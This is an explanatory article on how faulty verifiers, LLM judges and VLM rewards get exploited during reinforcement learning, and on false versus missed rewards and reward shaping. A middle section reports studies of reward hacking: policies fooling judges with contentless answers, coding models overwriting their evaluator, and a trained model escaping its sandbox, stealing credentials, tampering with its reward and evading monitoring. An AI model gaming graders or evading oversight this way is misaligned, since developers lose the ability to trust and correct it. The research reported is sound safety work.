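Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends on the true reward, so it doesn't change when the verifier rewards the trigger less often. A simpler explanation is that an unreliable trigger earns less reward than a right answer. A wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1. Once the policy's average reward passes 0.5, using the trigger becomes worse than average and training discourages it. At 80%, the policy has to become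 much more accurate before that happens, which fits Qwen's fall and recovery.

Some triggers reliably cause an error but are hard for the policy to produce. A verifier that accepted any answer within a certain length range mostly just delayed training, because the policy did not learn to hit the range consistently. The exception was a range around the usual length of the policy's answers.

### Alternating with a correct verifier

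If a perfect verifier exists but is expensive, a developer could use it on just a fraction of training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that when it was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. For "python", using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the steps that used it produced no updates, and all further learning came from the steps that used the perfect verifier. Because the policy kept using the trigger, the faulty verifier's error rate stayed close to 1, and a developer who dropped the perfect verifier after training had apparently recovered would have no protection left.

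### Flaws that nobody planted

Language-model judges have flaws that work much like that of the artificial verifier that accepts anything containing "python". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered one by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which compared each answer with a reference. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only the kind of phrase that opens a solution, which the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that one such phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

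Zhao and colleagues then tested ten answers with no content on a range of judges. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 9.0%, and Claude 4 0.7%. A larger judge was therefore not necessarily safer. Some judges trained specifically for grading also had isolated weaknesses. One accepted a blank answer to two thirds of the problems in the MATH dataset, although its average on the general questions was under 5%.

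The policy won't necessarily find such a flaw. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a rule-based checker and a small language model that rechecked the answers the rule had rejected. When the small model was off-the-shelf, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. They then fine-tuned the small model to grade more accurately. After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned version, the training reward surged and GPT-4o's assessment later fell steeply, because the policy had begun submitting single symbols and gibberish.

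The off-the-shelf judge had accepted many contentless answers when tested directly, so it was vulnerable, but the policy never exploited it. Neither the rule-based checker on its own nor xVerify, a model that gives its verdict without reasoning first, showed any sign of being exploited in training.

### Why only some runs collapse

Whether a policy finds a flaw in its judge can depend on chance. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a half-billion-parameter policy ten times on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter judge, changing only the random seed. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 of the run's 8,000 answers. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten runs on easier school problems. Most of the false rewards went to empty answers. No run collapsed after they fine-tuned the judge to reject answers without content.

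A small policy that rarely solves a problem is especially vulnerable to chance false rewards, because a single one can determine the whole update. Three runs with a stronger, 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false rewards, so it exploited the judge's flaw less than the small policy did, but still exploited it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this reasoning into a prediction. A policy can learn a trick only if it tries it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. If each training step has $N$ answers, the policy produces a pattern with probability $\hat p$, and the judge accepts the pattern at a false-positive rate of $\rho^+$, the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

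$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\rho^+$$

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. One that the policy writes only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The first pattern should become common in the policy's answers sooner, even though the second looks like the worse flaw when the judge is tested alone.

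To test this, they needed a policy that sometimes gave contentless answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 19 in 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of contentless answer, each at a controlled rate. They measured and recorded the exposures before training the policy against seven judges.

On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure, measured in rewarded answers per step. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. No pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 took off in these runs. In six further runs with two planted patterns, the recorded predictions were correct every time about which pattern would take off and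 roughly when.

No run on easy problems led to exploitation. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems but nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so the advantage of a false reward was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. As in the drawer experiment, a pattern spreads only if it earns more than the answers it competes with. This also explains why a second exploit sometimes replaced the first. Once most answers used the first pattern, another that the judge accepted even more often could displace it. Exposure measured before training does not predict this replacement.

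Lyu and colleagues also offer an explanation for Huang's result. They held the policy fixed and compared the same fine-tuned judge with the off-the-shelf model it came from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate overall but accepted the planted patterns more often. The policy exploited it in all three hard-problem runs, compared with one run for the off-the-shelf model.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers had to plant the habit. In the main runs, contentless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and policies without any planted patterns didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. But ordinary training data can also supply bad habits. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of the example solutions used for fine-tuning contained a hack, and two of the six models trained on them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

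Newer judges also accept these known patterns less often. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one of the contentless answers on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the others. The result doesn't show how the judge would respond to patterns outside the list, which a larger policy may find.

### Errors that stay unexploited, and errors found late

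Natural verifiers also make many mistakes that policies seem unable to use. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for basic Python problems raised the training reward by about eight points but barely affected accuracy on held-out problems. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps. A missing test case, like a wrong entry in an answer key, gives the policy little help on other problems.

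A policy may later learn to exploit an error that it has so far failed to exploit. In another experiment, coding models had permission to overwrite the program that evaluated them. Early attempts failed and the models went back to solving problems, so a developer who checked at that point would have seen nothing wrong. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. One small model ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

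### Whether the damage stays within the task

A policy that submits blank answers is useless for mathematics, but the failure is easy to notice. There is also evidence that learning to cheat during training can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to hack the reward on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training afterwards misbehaved in unrelated settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments and, as their title indicates, found it to some extent.

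One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is allowed. The model may still learn the hack, but it is then acting with the developer's permission rather than defying the developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial remedy that can still generalise in undesirable ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide bad behaviour behind cues in the context. A model treated this way might pass a general test but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

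Anthropic has since run a larger experiment, which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward function and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model they started from never attempted an unauthorised attack.

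The model expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader in its written reasoning, but it appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader or no way to gain from misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. They warn that the problem would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Anthropic had this difficulty with a released model. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, the company says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment that severe.

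Qi and colleagues chose the environments because they were hackable, so the experiment doesn't show how much hacking would be needed in ordinary training to produce such a model. Comparing the model with its starting point also doesn't separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of a large amount of extra reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for the real incidents, and simulated attacks can't support a much stronger claim.

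### Models that aim at the grader

The selectivity makes more sense if the model learned to pursue whatever the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that learned to do the task itself behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Their solution is to change what the model believes about the grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. Both copies then face the same choice, and the difference between their choices measures how far the model follows the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the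 test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 other coding tests, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

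Training a model to cheat on tests makes its behaviour depend more on the grader's supposed preferences. When the researchers applied their method to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, these preferences shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points for a version trained to cheat.

The o3 results do not show that errors in the reward caused the change. Attending to the grader raises reward in almost any environment, so reward-seeking might grow even if every reward were correct. The results are also weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, because the versions tested had no safety training. The trend was much stronger on some tests than on others.

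Reward-seeking would nevertheless make it harder to tell which errors a policy can trigger. The exposure calculation assumes that a policy finds flaws by chance, at a rate one can measure beforehand, but a model that reasons about its grader could search for them deliberately. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the model came across a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code to its solution because the script checked for it. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but nobody could have predicted it from a sample of the starting policy's answers.

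## Whether false rewards do more harm than missed rewards

When Egashira and colleagues introduced faults into an arithmetic verifier, false positives that the policy could trigger did far more harm than false negatives. Several robotics groups have drawn a general rule from similar results: withhold the reward when in doubt. That rule is sound only if missed rewards do less harm than false ones.

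### Flipping rewards in each direction

In an early test, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*) trained a robot arm to move its hand to a target position, with a positive reward whenever the hand was close enough. In some runs they randomly turned a share of the negative rewards positive (false rewards), and in others a share of the positive rewards negative (missed rewards). The arm still learned when it missed a very large share of its rewards, but its performance fell sharply as false rewards became more common.

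Lin and colleagues argue that a false reward encourages the arm to return to the wrong place, while an arm that misses some rewards can learn from the rest. But the flips were random, so no wrong place earned more than another on average. A better explanation is probably that the flips created many more false rewards than missed ones. If the hand is at the target in 20 of every 1,000 steps, flipping 10% of the negative rewards creates 98 false rewards, which outnumber the 20 true ones, while flipping 10% of the positive rewards removes only two.

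### Two failures of image-text similarity

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made the same claim about rewards from VLMs. The experiments used three games in which an agent rarely earns a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the agent must cross rooms, avoid enemies and collect keys. In a Minigrid task, it must touch objects in a maze of rooms in the right order. In Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, it must survive and gather materials. The agent received a list of written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and worked through them one at a time.

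The reward came from CLIP, which the researchers had fine-tuned on recordings of expert play. It measured the cosine similarity between the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$ and the current instruction $l$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{E(\tau)\cdot E(l)}{\lVert E(\tau)\rVert\,\lVert E(l)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ turns an image or text into a vector. The similarity is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, but a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the agent carried out the instruction.

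One failure is confusing similar instructions. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors may be close even though following them leads to very different results. The other is ignoring order and completeness. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn the reward for only picking up the tool, or for doing the steps in the wrong order.

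To test for these failures, Huang and colleagues played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the parts of two-step tasks and removed one part. The altered pairs of recordings and instructions still received high scores, even though the model had been fine-tuned on similar pairs as examples of mismatches. During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the model also missed many real successes, probably because the game's abstract shapes look unlike the images CLIP was trained on.

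The table compares agents by a score that combines their success rates on all the instructions. Scores are comparable only within the same game because the scales differ. All the agents also received the game's own rare rewards. An agent earned the curiosity reward by reaching situations it had not seen before.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
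| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM, latest image only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM, several images | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| VLM, latest image only, and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| VLM, several images, and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The VLM rewards alone were worse than no added reward in every game, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. Combined with curiosity, they helped very slightly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt performance a lot in the other games. False positives may not explain all of this. In Crafter, the fixed list of instructions did not cover what to do when a zombie attacked, so even perfect scoring might have held the agent back.

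### Comparing the two errors directly

Huang and colleagues then replaced the VLM with a simulated reward that used the game's internal state. One version left out a percentage of the rewards for completing instructions. Another gave all of those rewards, but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missed rewards did. The comparison is uneven because 10% of a map contains many more places than 10% of a list of instructions.

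A separate experiment in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge is more informative. The middle column shows the total reward the agent earned over training, so agents that learned sooner have higher values.

| Added reward | Reward over training | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All runs failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100% |
| Curiosity and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
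| Curiosity and small rewards for getting near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Curiosity and instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent with curiosity alone misses every instruction reward, but this lowered the result only from 0.608 to 0.550. False rewards did much more damage. Agents that could earn the instruction rewards in any order kept heading for the exit door without first fetching the key.

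But the first two rows support the opposite conclusion. Without curiosity, an agent that received every instruction reward always reached the goal, while one that missed them all never did. Missed rewards did little harm in the other runs because curiosity also guided the agent.

### The argument from pessimistic estimates

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, which uses a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. A heuristic $h(s)$ estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the true maximum. Training adds the heuristic to the ordinary reward $r$ and gives less weight to the distant future:

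$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\beta)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \beta\gamma$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value makes training rely more on the heuristic $h$. When a VLM reports that the agent has completed an instruction, $h$ rises because the agent seems closer to its goal. A false reward therefore makes $h$ too high, and a missed reward makes it too low.

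The loss caused by relying on $h$ is at most $(1-\beta)\gamma\,(B_1 + B_2)$, where

$$B_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad B_2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

and $\tilde V^*$ is the maximum value under the altered reward. $B_1$ adds up underestimates along the path of the best policy, $\pi^*$. $B_2$ adds up overestimates along the path of the policy in training, $\pi$. Since that policy tends to move towards states with inflated estimates, it may encounter more and more of them.

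The heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state, the best available action justifies the estimate:

$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s)$$

$B_2$ is then at most zero, so $B_1$ alone limits the loss. A single overestimate can break this condition, and Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives loosen the bound but false negatives do not.

The conclusion is too strong. Underestimates increase $B_1$, and a looser bound doesn't prove that the actual loss is larger. An underestimate can also break the condition. Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The true values of its current cell and the next one are 0.9 and 1. If $h$ is correct for the current cell but the model misses the next one and gives it 0, the best action justifies an estimate of only $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ for the current cell, which is less than its estimate of 0.9.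 The condition would hold if both estimates were 0. The argument therefore favours consistently low estimates and is less reassuring about a model that misses only some rewards.

### Paying once, above a threshold

The VLM rewards in these games paid out continuously until the agent had collected 2.0 for an instruction, so small undeserved payments could add up. Huang and colleagues propose a binary mutual-information reward, BiMI, which pays once and then moves on to the next instruction:

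$$r_{\text{BiMI}}(\tau,l) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge \hat q\} - p(l),\ 0\big)$$

$p(l \mid \tau)$ is the VLM's similarity score, and the first term is 1 if that score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. $p(l)$ is the share of time steps at which the signal fired under the previous version of the policy. A signal that fired on 5% of steps gives a reward of 0.95, while one that fired on 60% gives only 0.40, because if the agent seems to fulfil an instruction constantly, the signal is probably false.

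The researchers set the threshold $\hat q$ from the scores of correctly matched recordings and instructions, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. The threshold should therefore be near the 10th percentile of those scores. Their published pseudocode uses roughly the 90th, which would reject most correct matches, so it is unclear how strict the tested reward was.

| Reward from the latest image | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
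|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Single payment above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Full BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, but the agent still scored lower than one with curiosity alone (55.5). Combining BiMI with curiosity clearly beat curiosity alone in Montezuma's Revenge (0.267 against 0.174) and slightly beat it in Minigrid. The rewards based on several images followed much the same pattern.

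In Crafter, subtracting $p(l)$ made the agent worse. The agent has to drink repeatedly to survive, so a frequent signal may be correct, and BiMI reduced the reward for necessary behaviour. Even with curiosity added, the agent scored 11.0, well below the 16.8 achieved by an agent with no added reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which have long sequences of steps and very rare rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They say that giving some credit for partly correct attempts may help exploration in other settings.

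### False positives and false negatives at equal J

A fairer comparison holds Youden's index $J$ constant. Rad and colleagues did this in their two settings with $J = 0.3$, where missed rewards harmed the policy less than false ones did (it solved 16.0% of problems with missed rewards and 14.6% with false ones). They relate the gap to their theory of late training, in which the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. However, that theory favours the verifier with the false positives, which did worse.

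The same equation does predict the result when applied to early training. In the equation, learning speed is proportional to $J/\sigma$, so at equal $J$, learning is faster with the verifier whose rewards have the smaller standard deviation $\sigma$.

| Share of the policy's answers that are wrong | $\sigma$ with 70% of wrong answers accepted | $\sigma$ with 70% of right answers rejected | Faster learning |
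|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.44 | 0.19 | With missed rewards, by 2.3 times |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 | Equal |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.44 | With false rewards, by 2.6 times |

Random false rewards do more harm than random missed rewards while the policy is mostly wrong, and less once it is mostly right. The policy in the experiment failed on 87% of first attempts at the start and about 84% at the end, so false rewards should have been worse throughout the run. A stronger policy might have reversed the result.

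### Stricter judges for robots

In recent work, robotics researchers have mostly preferred missing some successes to rewarding failures. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improves a robot's policy using a video model that generates imagined attempts at a task. The policy learns to imitate the attempts that a VLM judges successful. When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 recordings, the VLM accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes, so over a third of the recordings it accepted were failures.

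They instead accepted a recording only if the VLM assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. False positives dropped substantially. After two rounds of training, average success on five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% when the policy imitated only successes from the real robot. Guo and colleagues did not test how much of this gain came from the threshold. A strict threshold also does unusually little harm in their system, because the policy learns nothing from a rejected recording. A missed success wastes one of the 500 attempts that the video model generates per task, but a false positive becomes an example to imitate.

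A developer can also make a VLM stricter by changing its instructions. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, start with as few as three recorded demonstrations. They cut each recording off at every time step, which yields many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM sees some of the judge's mistakes and rewrites the task description, and the new description replaces the old one if it scores higher on

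$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

In a task where the robot had to put away a can, the original description led the judge to accept every finished clip and 26.1% of unfinished ones, often as soon as the robot had picked up the can. With the rewritten description, the judge accepted no unfinished clips but only 68.8% of finished ones. $J$ fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, yet the policy learned the task much better.

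Success is rare early in training, which helps to explain this. Suppose the policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts and the rates from the clips apply. The original judge then gives 5 true rewards and about 25 false ones, while the stricter judge gives between 3 and 4 true rewards and no false ones. The false rewards are also systematic, since they go to a robot that picks up the can, which is easier than finishing the task. The rates are uncertain because Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the demonstrations they had used to choose the wording. But the method also helped a physical robot learn to put a lid on a pot, and the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-defined success test.

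### What missed rewards cost

Missed rewards can also do lasting harm. A policy can often work around a verifier's false negatives, as Qwen did by switching from English to Chinese, but it cannot do so if the verifier rejects correct answers across a whole domain. Gupta and Joshi report that such false negatives caused a plateau in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

False negatives may also be concentrated on the problems where the policy has most to learn. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time and writes eight answers. With a perfect verifier, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 57%. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers, that chance falls to 34%, and the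 policy learns nothing from a group of eight in which no answer is rewarded. The tests did not involve training, so the effect on a policy is an inference.

Direct evidence comes from a study by Xu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe. Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker rejected, 38.5% were correct. Training with the checker's natural errors was slower at first and ended at an accuracy of 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. The recheck added only 6% to the time per training step. Xu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers it let through, but any false positives it introduced evidently did less harm than the false negatives it removed would have done.

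Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritising precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising $J$. If errors are random, the better choice depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Neither measure is enough if the policy can learn to trigger false positives, because the precision measured before training will not hold during it.

A verifier with low precision can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that chooses the correct label by a vote among the policy's answers, with a verifier adjusting the weight of each vote. The verifier's precision was only 25 to 39%, but the weighted vote beat a simple majority on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier as a hard filter made the results worse.

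### When strictness starves learning

The strictest possible reward produces no false positives, but an agent learns nothing from it. Lin and colleagues came close to this when they rewarded a robot only if its camera image exactly matched an image of the goal. Two images from a continuous world are practically never identical, so the robot would never have earned a reward.

Relabelling goals solved this problem. After the robot has acted, training treats the image it reached as if it had been the goal, which guarantees a correct positive reward. With 45% of the training examples relabelled this way, the robot learned tasks such as pushing a rope into shape about as well as it did with rewards computed from the objects' true positions. The method suits tasks in which any outcome could have been the goal, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem cannot usually be relabelled as the right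 answer to another useful problem.

The search by Gumbsch and colleagues can fail in the same way. A description that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while the original description for the can task scores 0.75. Once the search finds such a description, it rarely moves on to others, so the researchers run it ten times from different starting points and keep the best result.

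The less often a policy succeeds, the less strict its reward can safely be. If the policy succeeds in 1% of attempts and the judge accepts 69% of successes, a true reward arrives about every 145 attempts. If the judge accepts only 10% of successes, one arrives about every 1,000 attempts. A developer can estimate this rate before training by checking how many of the starting policy's successes the judge accepts. If the judge accepts hardly any, the policy needs another source of guidance, such as demonstrations or the curiosity reward that kept missed rewards from doing much harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

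## Reward shaping: using the model's judgement as a hint

When an agent almost never earns a strict reward, a developer can keep that reward and add a foundation model's judgement as a hint. Researchers call this reward shaping. In language-model training, the term often means passing the model's score, which is the only reward, through a formula before training on it. A 1999 theorem shows that errors in an added hint don't change which policy is best, but it doesn't cover errors in a transformed score.

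### Bonuses that cancel out

A carelessly designed hint can lead an agent to pursue the hint instead of the goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a bicycle that must pass through a row of positions to reach a goal worth 100. Each move costs 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward then earns 2 and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

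Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward $R$ the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent gains when it enters a promising state and pays when it leaves. For any choice of $\Phi$, the best policies under $R+F$ are exactly the best policies under $R$.

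The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's choices cannot affect that amount, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy equally and leaves their order unchanged. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) writes out the same sum for endless episodes, where discounting removes the last term. The argument holds for any starting state and any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

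Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy look best.

### A wrong hint in a five-state corridor

An agent starts at C in a corridor of five states, A to E, and can step left or right. Reaching E ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose a model wrongly favours states closer to A and assigns potentials of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 from A to E. The table compares the potential-based bonus with a plain bonus of 0.2 for every step to a state with a higher potential.

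| Route from C | Original return | With the potential-based bonus | With the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to E | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One step left, then to E | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Back and forth between C and B for ever | 0 | −0.40 | 1.05 |

The potential-based bonus lowers every return by 0.40, the potential of C, so going straight to E remains best. The plain bonus makes endless shuffling better than reaching the goal. Even if the agent received the plain bonus only once, the detour through B would beat the direct route. A one-time reward like BiMI's therefore prevents repeated collection but does not guarantee the right policy.

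The wrong potential still slows learning. From C, a step left immediately earns $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.14$, while a step right earns −0.22, so an agent that has never found E will tend to drift left. Once at A, it loses 0.08 for every step it spends against the wall, which gradually cancels what it gained on the way. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. For those algorithms, a wrong potential is equivalent to bad initial estimates, which the agent can correct with experience.

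The most helpful potential is the true value of each state, which here is 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1 for A to D. With this potential, every step to the right earns exactly 0 and every step to the left earns less than 0, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

### A potential from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used a VLM to supply the potential. The robot first explores without guidance while the system stores camera images. The VLM then receives pairs of images with a short goal such as "Open a drawer", describes how they differ and picks the one closer to the goal. A small network learns scores $r_\psi$ from these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, and the potential is

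$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r_\psi(s)\big)$$

except in final states, where it is zero. The cap of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so reaching it still pays. Every 4,000 steps, the VLM labels 20 more pairs, the network trains on them, and the system recalculates the bonuses for all stored experience.

The experiments covered four tasks in Meta-World, where a simulated arm handles one object on a table, and three in Franka Kitchen, a more cluttered simulated scene. The task reward was 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position. The VLMs had 16 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. RL-VLM-F, one of the comparison methods, added the learned score directly to the task reward instead of using it as a potential.

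Averaged over five runs per task, adding the potential sped up learning in every task compared with the task reward alone. RL-VLM-F helped about as much with opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn a burner knob and flip a light switch. On the button task, learning with the potential was even faster than with a hand-designed reward that used the objects' exact positions. Gains in the kitchen tasks were slower and less reliable.

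The VLMs' labels were often wrong. Müller and Kudenko tested them on every ordered pair from 100 images per task. A labeller that always picked the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% |
| Burner knob | 70.2% |
| Light switch | 60.4% |
| Button | 59.4% |
| Window | 54.7% |
| Door | 48.5% |
| Drawer | 47.7% |

In Meta-World, the VLM chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of what it showed. This bias is systematic, but the robot cannot exploit it because the system shuffles the images. The bias mostly pushes the learned scores closer together, which weakens the hint.

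On the door and drawer tasks, agents still learned slightly faster than with the task reward alone, but the VLM's knowledge may not be the reason. In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with artificial labels of fixed accuracy and ran each setting 20 times. Agents with mostly wrong labels tended to learn more slowly at first, but even those with entirely wrong labels eventually did better than agents without a bonus. They suggest that almost any incentive to move around may help an agent that would otherwise have to find the goal by luck. They found that better-than-chance labels helped once accuracy reached 60%.

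The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. If the final potential is not zero, an agent can get extra return for being in a promising-looking state when time runs out. Suppose the reward for reaching E in the corridor were only 0.5 and the episode stopped after three steps with A's potential still at 0.8. Going straight to E would then return 0.05, while waiting at A would return 0.18 despite accomplishing nothing. The error is small in long discounted episodes. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Müller and Kudenko used, a leftover potential of 0.9 adds about 0.05 to the return after the 280 steps of a kitchen episode.

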